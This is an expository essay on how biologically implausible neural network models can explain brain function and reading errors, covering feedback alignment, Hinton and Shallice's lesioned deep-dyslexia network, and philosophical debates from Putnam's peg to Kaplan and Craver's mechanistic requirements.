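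Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, found that fixed, random return connections can do the job. Suppose that both have a strength of 1. Each hidden unit then receives a correction of 0.5, which is the wrong direction for the second unit. But if both activities rise by 0.5, the output changes by

(2 × 0.5) + (−1 × 0.5) = 0.5

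so it rises, as it should. If we draw the two sets of corrections as arrows, (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) are about 72° apart. Any direction less than 90° from the one that back-propagation gives will reduce the error if the step is small enough. At 72°, a small step of a given length achieves about a third as much as it would in the back-propagation direction.

The same feedback would be harmful if the forward weights were 1 and −2. The two sets of corrections would be about 108° apart, and the output would fall when it should rise. Random feedback is as likely to be harmful as helpful at first, so it would be useless if that stayed true. Lillicrap and colleagues found that it becomes useful through ordinary learning in the forward weights.

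Suppose the hidden units are linear, so their activities can be negative, and all the forward weights start near zero. When the output is too low, feedback weights of (1, 1) change the hidden units' incoming weights so that the same input makes both units more active. Each output weight then changes in proportion to the error times the activity of its hidden unit. The error and both activities are positive, so both output weights rise. When the output is too high, the error is negative and the feedback pushes both hidden activities below zero. The product of error and activity is again positive, so both output weights still rise. The forward weights come to resemble the feedback weights, which is why Lillicrap and colleagues called the method feedback alignment.

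In their simulations, the angle between the two sets of corrections started at about 90° on average and then shrank, though not to zero. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. It misclassified 2.1% of the test images when trained with feedback alignment and 2.4% when trained with back-propagation. When they removed half of the forward and feedback connections at random, so that many pairs of cells no longer had connections in both directions, the network trained with feedback alignment still misclassified only 2.4%. Individual error signals can therefore be useful without a copy of the forward weights, at least on a task of this difficulty.

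### Feedback alignment on harder tasks

*Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Nøkland, 2016) simplified the method by sending the output error directly to every hidden layer over random connections, instead of passing it back one layer at a time. In networks where each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, this worked almost as well as back-propagation for classifying images of digits and the small photographs in the CIFAR collection.

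Results on harder tasks were less encouraging. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues tested versions of feedback alignment and of target propagation, which sends each hidden layer a desired activity instead of an error. Many of these methods worked well on digits, but they did significantly worse than back-propagation on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The gap was especially large in networks whose units each received input from only a small patch of the image. This is a problem for using these methods as theories of the brain, because neurons in the early visual cortex also respond to small patches.

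According to *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways* (2022), feedback alignment learned poorly even on digits when the network had five layers and updated its weights after each example. Nøkland had fitted the training data perfectly in very deep networks, so the outcome seems to depend on how the feedback connections are arranged and how the network is trained. These failures make the original form of feedback alignment doubtful as a general account of learning in the cortex, but they concern particular algorithms at the time they were tested and don't show whether the brain uses a better one.

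### Error signals as changes in activity

*Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020), a review that Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote, argued that the brain may not need to send errors as a separate kind of signal. Feedback connections could instead change the activity of neurons, and that change could represent the error.

Suppose the output unit with weights of 2 and −1 produces its answer and something then nudges it up by 0.05, towards the right answer. Return connections of the same strengths would add 0.1 to the first hidden unit's input and −0.05 to the second's. Each hidden unit's activity would change by that amount times the slope of its activation function, which is the correction back-propagation would give for a small error. A synapse can then change in proportion to both the activity arriving at it and the change in the receiving cell's activity, which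 are both available at the synapse.

The supplement to the review works through such a case, but it assumes that the return weights equal the forward weights and that learning has already made them reproduce the hidden activities perfectly when nothing has nudged the output. The proposal therefore removes the need for a separate error signal, but the problem of matching the weights remains unless a method such as feedback alignment can solve it.

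The supplement also considers the objection that neurons send pulses instead of smoothly varying numbers. A train of pulses gives a noisy reading of a cell's firing rate, and learning in many small steps tolerates noise that has no consistent bias. For tasks that unfold over time, the standard method requires each unit to remember its activity at many past moments, and Lillicrap and colleagues found it much harder to see how the cortex could do this.

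### Looking for error signals in neurons

UC San Diego's press release *Strategy Used by Artificial Neural Nets Discovered in Memory Systems* (1997) presented an early experiment as an answer to critics of back-propagation. Mu-ming Poo's team studied simple networks of three neurons from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. When the researchers weakened a synapse at the end of a neuron's axon, the weakening spread to synapses on the same neuron's dendrites, against the usual direction of signalling. But the experiment had no task and no right answer, so this spread was not evidence of an error signal.

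Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT published a more direct test in *Nature* in February 2026. The preprint, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, describes training mice to rotate a striped pattern to a target angle by changing the activity of two groups of four or five neurons. The researchers defined how these neurons controlled the pattern, so they knew what each one contributed to success, which is almost impossible to know in an ordinary task. They recorded from the neurons' cell bodies and from the far ends of their dendrites, because some theories hold that feedback arrives in a separate part of the dendrites from ordinary input.

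The relative size of the signals in the two places carried information about reward and error. According to MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, the feedback was specific to individual neurons, so each could adjust its activity in the right direction. This is evidence against the idea that the cortex learns only from the same reward signal sent to every cell. It does not distinguish back-propagation from feedback alignment, which also sends different signals to different cells. The recorded neurons also controlled the pattern directly, which makes them more like output units than hidden units. The hard part of back-propagation is finding the right correction for a cell that affects the result only through other cells, and this task did not isolate that problem.

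### Explaining what was learned and how

An explanation of what the parietal cortex has learned can be correct even if nobody knows how the cortex learned it. Zipser and Andersen's explanation of gain fields is an example. It relies on the inputs, the task and the layers, and Mazzoni and colleagues showed that it still holds under at least one other learning rule. However, it covers only some of the neurons, and nobody had found cells in area 7a that correspond to the network's output units. These are reasons to doubt that the explanation is complete, but they are unrelated to back-propagation.

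If both rules produce much the same hidden units, researchers cannot tell which rule a monkey's brain used by recording gain fields after it has learned the task. They have to observe learning while it happens. Andersen and Zipser pointed out that adults quickly recalibrate when they look through prisms that distort space. An account of how the parietal cortex learns should predict how fast people recalibrate, what errors they make and what signals their neurons receive in the process. Back-propagation and a single reward give different predictions about those signals. Error also declines smoothly with back-propagation but jumps about with a single reward.

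## Damaged reading networks

Zipser and Andersen could compare their hidden units with recordings from single neurons. Psychologists who study reading had no such recordings for the meanings of words, but they could study the characteristic mistakes of people who lose part of their ability to read after a brain injury. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice published a network that, when damaged, made one of the oddest combinations of mistakes seen in such patients. They had trained it by back-propagation, and none of its units stands for a particular neuron. It is probably the best early case of a connectionist model that explains behaviour without modelling individual neurons.

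### Deep dyslexia

People with deep dyslexia could read normally before their brain injury, but afterwards they sometimes replace a written word with another of similar meaning, such as "ocean" for RIVER. Plaut and Shallice's *Deep Dyslexia* (1993), which extended Hinton and Shallice's work, lists many other symptoms. Patients also make visual errors, such as "sandals" for SCANDAL, and mixed errors, such as "skirt" for SHIRT, which is similar in both spelling and meaning. They cannot read invented words aloud, and they usually find concrete words easier than abstract ones. One patient, KF, read 73% of concrete words but only 14% of abstract ones.

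Psychologists had usually drawn reading as boxes joined by arrows, with separate boxes for recognising letters, retrieving a meaning and finding the spoken word. In such a diagram, a visual error, such as reading SCANDAL as "sandals", suggests a fault near the letters, and a semantic error, such as reading RIVER as "ocean", suggests a fault near the meanings. The diagram doesn't easily explain why almost everyone who makes semantic errors also makes visual ones. The relevant parts of the brain may lie so close together that one injury usually damages several of them. But in that case a fair number of patients should make only one kind of error, and by 1993 researchers had described just three who made semantic errors but few or no visual ones.

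### A network that reads for meaning

Hinton and Shallice trained their network to produce the meanings of 40 three- or four-letter words, eight from each of five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. The network had 28 input units for letters in particular positions and 68 output units for features of meaning, such as "brown", "has legs" and "found on farms". An average word had about 15 features. Spelling gave no clue to meaning. About 36% of word pairs shared a letter and 18% shared a category, so about 6.5% would share both by chance, and 6.2% did.

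A layer of 40 intermediate units connected the letters to the features. The features also sent signals to 60 "clean-up" units, which sent signals back. Through this loop, combinations of features could influence other features. For example, something green and found in woods is probably alive, though neither fact alone implies it. To keep the network small, Hinton and Shallice included only a random quarter of the possible connections between layers, about 3,300 in all. The network updated its units seven times for each word, and after about 1,000 passes through the list every feature was within 0.1 of its correct value.

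Hinton and Shallice then removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights. A damaged network rarely produces a perfect meaning, so they needed a rule for matching its output to a word. They treated each meaning as a 68-dimensional vector and measured the cosine of the angle between the output and each word's correct meaning. The output counted as a response if the cosine for the best match was above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than for any other word. Otherwise it counted as an omission. For example, if a word has 15 features and the output has 13 of them plus two wrong ones, the cosine is 13/15, or about 0.87, which is above the threshold. With 12 right and three wrong, the cosine is exactly 0.8, so the match fails.

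Almost every kind of damage produced visual, semantic and mixed errors at rates above chance. The only exception was damage to the connections from the features to the clean-up units, which the network withstood best. Plaut and Shallice rebuilt the network and obtained the following percentages of errors of each type, averaged over lesions that left between 15% and 85% of words correct.

| Damaged connections | Visual | Mixed | Semantic | Unrelated |
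|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 30.3 | 36.5 | 24.6 | 8.5 |
| Intermediate units to features | 8.1 | 46.5 | 41.9 | 3.5 |
| Clean-up units to features | 6.1 | 61.2 | 32.7 | 0 |
| Words chosen at random | 29.9 | 6.2 | 11.8 | 52.2 |

Visual errors are best compared with unrelated errors. A network that chose words at random would make about 0.6 visual errors for every unrelated one. With damage between the intermediate units and the features, the network made 2.3, even though purely visual errors were a small share of the total. Damage near the letters produced relatively more visual errors and damage near the meanings relatively more semantic ones, but a single lesion in either place was enough to produce both.

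### How one lesion produces both kinds of error

The explanation depends on how the network settles. At any moment, the activity of its 68 feature units corresponds to a point in the space of meanings. As the units influence one another, the point moves, and in the trained network it comes to rest at the meaning of a known word. Modellers call this resting point an attractor. The starting points that lead to it make up its basin of attraction.

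If the space were a map, the meanings of CAT and DOG would be close together in the east and COT's would be far away in the west. CAT and COT look alike, and networks have difficulty producing very different outputs from similar inputs. The network therefore first places the two words at neighbouring points in the middle, one just inside CAT's basin and the other just inside COT's. The clean-up loop then moves each word to its own meaning.

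Damage to the loop shifts the boundaries between basins. The starting point for CAT may now fall in COT's basin, so the network makes a visual error even though only its system for meanings is damaged. Damage nearer the letters moves the starting point instead. CAT may then start in COT's basin, or in DOG's, which is nearby because the meanings are similar. RAT resembles CAT in both spelling and meaning, so either similarity can lead to the starting point falling in RAT's basin. In each case, the remaining clean-up process turns a slightly wrong pattern into a complete but wrong word.

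Like the account of the symmetry network, this explanation is both mechanistic and high-level. It would apply to any system that converts spellings into meanings by settling into stable states, and it does not depend on the network having 40 intermediate units or on any particular weight.

### Changing the design

Hinton and Shallice had studied essentially one design, so its details might have caused the result. Plaut and Shallice built five others. One had no direct connections between features, and another had far fewer units but connected every unit to all those in the next layer. They also tried putting the clean-up loop before the features, having the intermediate units do the cleaning up, and combining a clean-up loop with feedback to the intermediate units. All five networks still produced a mixture of visual and semantic errors when damaged. The mixture was incomplete only at a few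 sites where damage caused hardly any errors.

If the explanation is right, a network should make errors only when a working attractor comes after the damage, because nothing else would turn a corrupted pattern into a wrong word. In the network with its clean-up loop before the features, damage after the loop produced errors on 0.2% of trials. Damaging the same connections in a network with the loop at the level of meaning produced errors on 3.7% of trials. Most of the other failures were omissions.

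Plaut and Shallice also attached a second network, with its own attractors, that converted meanings into speech sounds. Damage to the clean-up loop for meanings had previously caused very few errors but now caused a substantial number. Damage to the new clean-up loop for sounds left half the words correct on average and again caused almost no errors. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since adding an attractor beyond the damage brought the errors back.

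Stronger attractors should produce more errors as well as more correct answers. Two features can influence a third through a clean-up unit only if three connections are all present. In a network with a quarter of the possible connections, the chance that any one clean-up unit has all three is 0.25³, or about 1.6%, whereas in a fully connected network every unit has them. After 30% of the connections from the letters were removed, the fully connected network read 38% of words correctly and misread 32%, compared with 22% and 12% for the sparsely connected network. Both differences are in the predicted direction, although the networks also differed in their number of units, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of connection density.

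Hinton and Shallice also found more mixed errors than coincidence would produce, as researchers had in KF and another patient, but this finding was less robust. Because 18% of word pairs share a category, some visual errors will also be semantic by chance. In the rebuilt network with damage near the letters, 30.3% of errors were purely visual, which implies that 30.3 × 0.18/0.82 = 6.7% were mixed by chance. The purely semantic errors imply another 24.6 × 0.36/0.64 = 13.8%. Chance therefore accounts for 20.5%, but 36.5% of errors were mixed. For the network without direct connections between features, the same calculation gives 19.8%, but only 14.9% of errors were mixed.

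Plaut and Shallice found the excess only in some designs. They tentatively suggested that it appears when the network deals with spelling and meaning at the same stage, and disappears when strong attractors for meaning form a separate, later stage. If so, the excess in patients may be a clue to how their reading system is arranged, but having attractors is not enough to produce it.

A third result depended on the network's random starting weights. After one kind of lesion, Hinton and Shallice's network read 75% of food words correctly and no more than 34% in any other category. A second network that differed only in its starting weights did not show this effect. Neuropsychologists find such selective effects interesting, and someone who had seen only the first network might have drawn conclusions from this one.

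### A different learning rule

Plaut and Shallice acknowledged Crick's objection to back-propagation. Hinton and Shallice had replied that they were modelling how skilled reading breaks down, not how people acquire it, and that back-propagation was only a convenient way to find suitable weights. Their reply holds only if another procedure would find weights with similar properties, which modellers often assumed but rarely checked.

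Plaut and Shallice checked it with a deterministic Boltzmann machine. During training, the network first settles with only part of the information about a word, such as its spelling. It then runs again with the correct spelling, meaning and sound all supplied. In each run, the activities of every two connected units are multiplied together, and the weight between them changes in proportion to the second product minus the first. If two units have activities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the first run and 0.8 and 0.9 in the second, the products are 0.16 and 0.72, so the weight rises in proportion to 0.56. No separate error signal travels backwards, but the method still relies on connections that have the same strength in both directions.

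Lesions throughout this network again produced visual, semantic and mixed errors. Some patients are more confident in their visual errors than in their semantic ones, and the damaged network similarly settled into visual errors faster, in 127 steps on average compared with 139 for semantic errors. Settling time is only a rough stand-in for confidence, so the agreement on reading errors is the more important finding. Many patients can also distinguish real words from invented ones even when they cannot read the real ones. Hinton and Shallice had failed to reproduce this ability, but the new network kept it after damage. As with the gain fields in the parietal cortex, the explanation of the trained network's behaviour did not depend on back-propagation.

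### Concrete and abstract words

All of Hinton and Shallice's words were concrete, so they could not compare words like RIVER with abstract words like JUSTICE. Plaut and Shallice trained another network on 20 pairs of concrete and abstract words, such as ROPE and ROLE, which differ by one letter. They gave the concrete words an average of 18.2 features and the abstract words 4.7. They based this choice on Gregory Jones's finding that people can more easily think of facts about things that are easy to picture.

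When Plaut and Shallice removed 20% of the connections from the letters, the network read 53% of the concrete words but only 25% of the abstract ones. They had in a sense built in this advantage by giving concrete words richer meanings. More interestingly, severe damage to the clean-up loop reversed the advantage. With 70% of the connections from the features to the clean-up units removed, the network read 28% of the concrete words and 43% of the abstract ones.

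Concrete words have more features than abstract words, and the clean-up loop can use these features to compensate for poor input. Concrete words therefore benefit more when the loop is intact and the input is poor, but suffer more when the loop is badly damaged. One known patient, CAV, showed this reversed pattern. He read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. A single patient is weak evidence, but an account that says only that abstract meanings are more fragile could not explain his results.

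### Word entries or attractors

These results bear on the 1985 dispute over whether connectionist models concern only the brain's hardware. Donald Broadbent held that they did, but conceded that the brain probably stores memories in a distributed way, across many connections. Rumelhart and McClelland placed their model at the level of the algorithm, where it competed with models such as John Morton's logogen model. In Morton's model, each known word has its own detector, called a logogen, that collects evidence for it.

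Broadbent also argued that a system with a separate store for each item could perform any computation that a distributed system could. Rumelhart and McClelland thought this was irrelevant because psychologists want to know which procedure people use. They saw logogens as an approximation to something that emerges from many connections and can be partly present. In a distributed system, they wrote, there is "no problem with having the functional equivalent of half a logogen". They also thought the hardware mattered, because an algorithm that needs more separate memories than the brain has synapses, or more than about one sequential step per millisecond, is a poor candidate for what people do.

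The two views make different predictions about deep dyslexia. Some theories explain a reading error by saying that the patient has lost the mental entry for the printed word and gives the closest word whose entry survives. If so, the patient should be able to read any word they produce by mistake. Yet one patient, DE, read SWEAR as "curse" but could not read CURSE. Another, GR, read THUNDER as "storm" and STORM as "thunder".

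The damaged network that Plaut and Shallice tested for this pattern correctly read only 64% of the words it had produced as errors. It gave no response to 31% and misread the other 5%. After damage, a word's attractor can still capture some starting points but miss others, including the one that the word's own letters produce. Two of the other networks occasionally read each of two words as the other, as GR did. A defender of separate entries could say that damage weakens entries instead of deleting them, but this would concede much of what Rumelhart and McClelland meant by half a logogen. So psychological evidence can count for or against a distributed model, though Broadbent had denied this.

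### When a network becomes a theory

In 1991 the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that a network that reproduces data is not yet a theory. Someone can build and train a successful network without knowing which of its properties made it succeed, and then it is unclear what the network implies about people. McCloskey suggested that theorists might use networks the way biologists use laboratory animals, as simpler systems to study on the way to an explanation.

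Hinton and Shallice's original simulation was open to this objection. Plaut and Shallice wrote that there was "little understanding of what underlying principles are responsible" for its success, and their own experiments did much to answer the objection. They attributed the symptoms to four properties: distributed representations of spelling and meaning, learning that gradually reduces error, attractors for word meanings, and richer meanings for concrete words. These claims can be stated without describing any particular program, and they imply, for example, that a system without attractors beyond the damage will mostly fail to respond instead of producing wrong words. By McCloskey's standard, they are a theory of the mixture of visual and semantic errors. Hinton and Shallice had no such theory for the special treatment of food words, only a network that showed it.

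The simulations may not show how people read, because they used tiny vocabularies and hand-picked features, and most lesions produced errors less often than patients make them. Studies of healthy readers give better support to the theory that people read by settling into attractors. If the theory is right, anything that disturbs the starting point should produce the same mixture of errors, with or without brain damage. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that healthy people make both visual and semantic errors when they try to recognise degraded words, and that the network does too when its input is degraded. McLeod, Plaut and Shallice (2001) concluded that normal reading for meaning may involve attractors. This caution is justified because some other process that is sensitive to both spelling and meaning could produce the same errors.

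The philosopher Catherine Stinson offers a general defence of models like these in *From Implausible Artificial Neurons to Idealized Cognitive Models* (2019). She argues that philosophers of science can make sense of implausible neurons just as they do of idealizations in other fields. Her earlier dissertation, *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models* (2013), describes what such a model could share with a brain. It proposes that connectionist models approximate "generic mechanisms", which are types of mechanism that many particular systems instantiate. Systems that instantiate the same type share its causal powers.

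Settling into stable states through feedback may plausibly be such a mechanism. The reading networks had different connections and learning rules, but they shared this process, and it explained their errors. Under Stinson's proposal, it is reasonable to learn about brains from networks with unrealistic units, provided that brains contain the same generic mechanism. Crick could fairly ask for evidence from inside the brain that they do, which experiments on networks cannot supply.

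William Bechtel, another philosopher, argued in 1994 that symbolic models took their inspiration from too high a level and connectionist models from too low a level, so researchers still had to discover the principles by which cognition is organised. The reading networks partly support this view. A list of 3,300 weights would not have explained why CAT becomes "cot", and Plaut and Shallice needed many further simulations to identify what mattered. But the principle they found, the basin of attraction, concerns a whole pattern of activity rather than individual units, so looking for one in a reader's brain would require following many cells at once as the person recognised a word.

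## Putnam's peg and the case for leaving detail out

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1970s about whether high-level accounts, such as the one that uses basins of attraction to explain reading errors, explain better than low-level ones or are only easier to follow. Their favourite example is Putnam's square peg and round hole.

### A peg and two holes

In *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975), Putnam imagined a board with two holes, a square one inch on each side and a circle one inch across. A rigid cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole with 1/16 of an inch to spare, but not through the round hole, because the diagonal of each face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches.

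A physicist with unlimited patience could instead describe the peg and board atom by atom, calculate where every atom goes when someone pushes, and find that the peg sticks at the round hole. Putnam did not care whether we call this a non-explanation or, in a word that Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, quotes, a "terrible" explanation. His argument has five steps:

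1. The peg would pass through the square hole and not the round one whatever its atoms were like, as long as the peg and board kept their shapes, sizes and rigidity.
2. A detail is irrelevant to the target if changing it would leave the target as it is while those features stay the same.
3. So the particular arrangement of the atoms is irrelevant.
4. An explanation is better if it leaves out irrelevant detail and applies to more cases.
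5. So the geometrical explanation is better than the atomic one.

Step 1 is a claim of multiple realization. If mental abilities are related to neurons as the peg's shape is related to its atoms, the same reasoning favours psychological explanations over neural ones, which is what Putnam wanted to show. He did not deny that the atoms determine the shape.

In a 1973 version of the argument, Putnam claimed that deducing a system's behaviour from its particles does not explain it, because the deduction buries the relevant features under irrelevant ones. Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, replied that one could equally say that every such deduction explains the behaviour, but only some explanations are revealing. On Lugg's reading, the peg example shows only what people find helpful. Putnam's supporters need a test of relevance that does not depend on this if the example is to show more.

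### When a detail stops making a difference

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect. *Proportionality* (2021) describes his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Saying that she pecked because the target was scarlet suggests that she would have ignored a crimson one. It is better to say that she pecked because it was red, and Yablo held that this claim is true while the one about scarlet is false. A cause can also be too general, since saying that she pecked because the target was coloured would suggest that she pecks at blue ones too.

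The philosopher James Woodward describes proportionality slightly differently in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, as the extent to which a causal claim represents all the dependencies that matter to the effect. A table listing every shade and whether Sophie pecks at it would also represent them all. Woodward accepts this in *Explanatory autonomy* (2018), so his version of proportionality permits a coarse description without requiring one, which is too weak to support step 5.

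Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that criteria of this kind lead to explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are almost empty. The Sophie example can illustrate both problems. If we consider only scarlet and blue targets, Sophie pecks at all the scarlet ones and no others, so the overly specific description "scarlet" meets the criteria. If we consider every situation in which she might peck, including ones where someone offers her food, the description that best matches her pecking is "something that makes Sophie peck", which explains nothing.

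Woodward's 2018 paper adds a condition that suits the peg better. It applies when a high-level variable and some low-level variables all affect the target. The low-level variables are conditionally irrelevant if, once we fix the value of the high-level variable, changing them in ways consistent with that value makes no further difference to the target. The peg's atoms affect whether it fits, since they could be rearranged into a thin rod that passes through both holes. But once we fix the shapes, sizes and rigidity, no further rearrangement matters. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's condition, points out that the condition can hold in part, with some low-level details becoming irrelevant while others still matter.

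We can apply this test to a network. In the symmetry network, given that only symmetrical patterns cancel, the exact ratio of the weights makes no further difference, so the high-level account can leave it out.

The condition does not strictly require multiple realization. In *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*, Haug gives the example of a ball that moves in a straight line without spinning. One set of equations describes its motion and its spin, and sets the spin to zero. Another describes only its motion. Both apply to exactly the same balls, but Haug thinks the second explains the ball's position better because spin is irrelevant to it. He argues that types of atom and angles between bonds would likewise be irrelevant to the peg even if only one arrangement of atoms could make a square one.

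This would help connectionists, because philosophers disagree about how far mental abilities are multiply realized. Haug argues that the atoms are irrelevant because people can confirm that such pegs do not fit round holes without knowing anything about atoms. But that only shows that we can know the rule without knowing about the atoms. To find out whether the atoms make a difference, we would usually try pegs of wood, brass and plastic, which means looking at several realizations.

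### Sober's objection

Sober thinks that Putnam mistook giving too much explanation for giving none. It is a mistake to say that the peg fits only one hole because it is green, since the colour has no effect on the outcome, but describing the atoms only gives more detail than Putnam wanted. Yet step 2 treats the two cases alike, because both the colour and the atoms could have been different without changing the result, as long as the dimensions stayed the same.

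Woodward's condition can separate the peg's color from the arrangement of its atoms. Repainting the peg never changes which hole it fits, but rearranging its atoms can, unless its shape, size and rigidity stay the same. This concedes a good deal to Sober, because it means that the atoms are causes of the outcome, though they affect it only through those three properties.

Sober has a further objection, which also applies to conditional irrelevance. Suppose a cat knocks a lamp off a table and the lamp breaks. Given that the lamp fell as it did, it makes no difference to the breakage whether a cat, a child or a draught was responsible. By Putnam's reasoning the cat would be irrelevant, but mentioning the cat is a good answer to why the lamp broke, so a detail can be conditionally irrelevant and still explain the outcome.

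Sober's main example is smoking. Suppose that cigarettes contain one of two carcinogens, and that each is in half of all brands. (The numbers are invented.) One gives a smoker a 30% chance of lung cancer and the other a 10% chance. The probability for smokers in general is the average:

(0.5 × 0.30) + (0.5 × 0.10) = 0.20

The explanation "he smoked" applies to more patients than "he inhaled the first carcinogen", but the more specific explanation gives the right probability for this patient. Sober adds that the carcinogens might cause different tumours that respond to different treatments. He remarks that it is perhaps good for cancer research that oncologists have not adopted Putnam's argument.

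Putnam's peg meets Woodward's condition, but the smoking case fails it because the carcinogen still matters once we know that the patient smoked. Both cases involve multiple realization, so multiple realization alone cannot show that the low-level details are irrelevant. Showing that requires checking whether the different realizations have the same effect on the target.

Sober goes further and says that even where they do, the choice between a broad explanation and a deep one is a matter of taste. "Science has room for both lumpers and splitters", he writes. Scientists have good reason to prefer a unified theory when deciding what to believe, because in many circumstances it will predict better. But Putnam asks which of two accounts explains better when we already accept both as true, and Sober thinks that question has no objective answer.

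Sober makes a similar reply to Jerry Fodor, who had argued that low-level laws cannot explain a high-level law if the high-level property has many realizations. The explanation would need a long list of realizations joined by "or", and Fodor denied that such a list could express a law. Sober answers that nobody objects to the law that water boils above 100 °C, even though it covers 101 °C, 102 °C and so on. If each item on the list leads to the right result, he thinks the list makes it less mysterious why the high-level law holds.

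I think the geometrical account has one advantage that "taste" leaves out. The atomic calculation for one peg does not show that a brass peg would behave in the same way. To find that out from the atoms, you would need to calculate many cases and notice that they share a shape. But Sober is right that this makes the geometrical account the better answer to the question of what the pegs have in common, and it does not make the atomic account a failed explanation of the single peg.

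### Models that misdescribe their target and still explain

Every statement in the peg explanation is true or nearly true. The peg is not perfectly rigid, but it is rigid enough that this doesn't affect whether it fits through the hole. Crick's complaint was about models built on false assumptions, such as that one cell excites some neighbours and inhibits others. The peg example supports abstraction, which is leaving out detail such as the atoms, but that defence does not automatically extend to idealization, which is assuming something false.

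The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defended idealization in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). One of their examples is a simulation of a fluid as particles on a triangular grid. Each particle moves one step at a time in one of six directions, and collisions conserve the number of particles and their total momentum. Averaged over many grid points, the particles flow through pipes and around obstacles much as water does, although no real fluid consists of particles moving on a grid.

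Batterman and Rice argue that the simulation explains the flow of water because physicists can show that its differences from water do not affect large-scale flow, not because it resembles water. The method they have in mind, renormalization, replaces small blocks of a system with averages, treats the blocks as new parts, and repeats. Differences that shrink with every round cannot matter on a large scale. Some details do affect large-scale flow, however. An earlier simulation on a square grid, with four directions of movement, did not flow like a real fluid because its behaviour depended too much on the direction of the grid.

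Marc Lange replied in 2015 that this account may be no different from the view it was meant to replace. In both the simulation and water, momentum is conserved, particles interact only with near neighbours, and large-scale behaviour is the same in all directions. If the flow depends on these shared features, they seem to explain it, and the mathematics shows that they are enough. On either view, we can ignore the simulation's false details only because someone has shown that they don't affect the flow.

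Lauren Ross applied the idea to neurons in 2015. Some neurons begin to fire very slowly when their input current rises just above a threshold, and speed up smoothly as the current increases. Others start abruptly at a much higher rate. The slow starters have many different combinations of ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. The mathematicians Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell showed that detailed models of such cells can all be transformed, near the threshold, into the same simple equation:

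dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) × I

Here θ is the cell's position in its firing cycle and I is the input minus the threshold. For a constant positive I, the equation gives a firing rate of √I/π. In the model's units, the rate is about 0.032 when I is 0.01, and quadrupling I doubles the rate. As the input falls towards the threshold, the rate falls towards zero, which is the behaviour to be explained.

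Ross argued that the transformation explains why cells with different channels share this behaviour, although θ does not stand for any one part of a cell. It would not explain well why a particular cell fires 40 times a second, because the cell's channels determine how the equation's units convert to seconds and amperes. For connectionists, this is a stronger case than Putnam's peg because it concerns real neurons. But it depends on deriving the equation mathematically from detailed models, and nobody has such a derivation for most connectionist models.

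### The demand that models map onto mechanisms

Ross was arguing against the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver. In 2011 they had claimed that the variables in an explanatory model in neuroscience must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon being explained, and that the mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations in the mechanism.

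Craver's wider view of explanation shows the reason for the condition most clearly. On this view, a model explains a phenomenon only if it describes the structures that are really responsible for it. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, imagines a lecturer who teaches that black holes inside cells produce nerve impulses. The students may understand the lecture and repeat it in the exam, but it does not explain nerve impulses, because black holes do not produce them. Elegance and ease of understanding matter for communication but cannot make a false account explanatory.

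Kaplan and Craver's main example is a model of finger movements by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz. If people wag both index fingers in the same direction, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, at some point the fingers suddenly switch to moving in mirror image. The model describes the change in φ, the difference between the two fingers' positions in their cycles:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

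The wiper pattern corresponds to φ = 180°. Near that value, a small deviation changes at a rate of (a − 4b) times its size. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the factor is −1, so deviations die away and the pattern is stable. Lowering b to 0.2 makes the factor +0.2, so deviations grow and the fingers leave the pattern. If b/a falls as people speed up, the fingers switch patterns when it drops below 1/4.

The equation fits the switch well and predicted other effects, such as larger fluctuations just before it. Kaplan and Craver say it describes the phenomenon without explaining it, because a and b do not correspond to anything in the brain, muscles or nerves. The equation does not explain why b/a falls with speed. Supporters of the model can say it shows what the switch depends on, but until they can identify b/a independently, their evidence for its value is mostly the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

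Putnam's peg passes Kaplan and Craver's test. The lengths in the geometrical account are lengths of real edges, and the relation between them is why the peg's corners hit the wood. So one can accept Putnam's example and still reject the finger model. The dispute with mechanists is therefore not about whether an explanation may leave out atoms.

Kaplan wrote in 2011 that a more accurate and detailed model explains better, other things being equal. Critics took this to mean that a perfect explanation would include everything. In *Are More Details Better?*, published in 2020, Craver and Kaplan said that only relevant details count. They also said that what is being explained must be a contrast, such as why a cell fires rather than stays silent, or why it fires 40 times a second rather than 20. Different facts about the cell are relevant to each. For a given contrast, a model that includes more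 of the relevant facts explains more.

This removes much of the disagreement with Putnam, but it leaves open what "relevant" means. If a detail is relevant whenever changing it could change the target, the peg's atoms are relevant and adding them improves the explanation. If relevance depends on what we have already fixed, the atoms add nothing once the shape is fixed. Woodward's condition implies the second reading. Craver's own requirement that a model include all and only the relevant information could support either.

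### Weiskopf's defence of cognitive models

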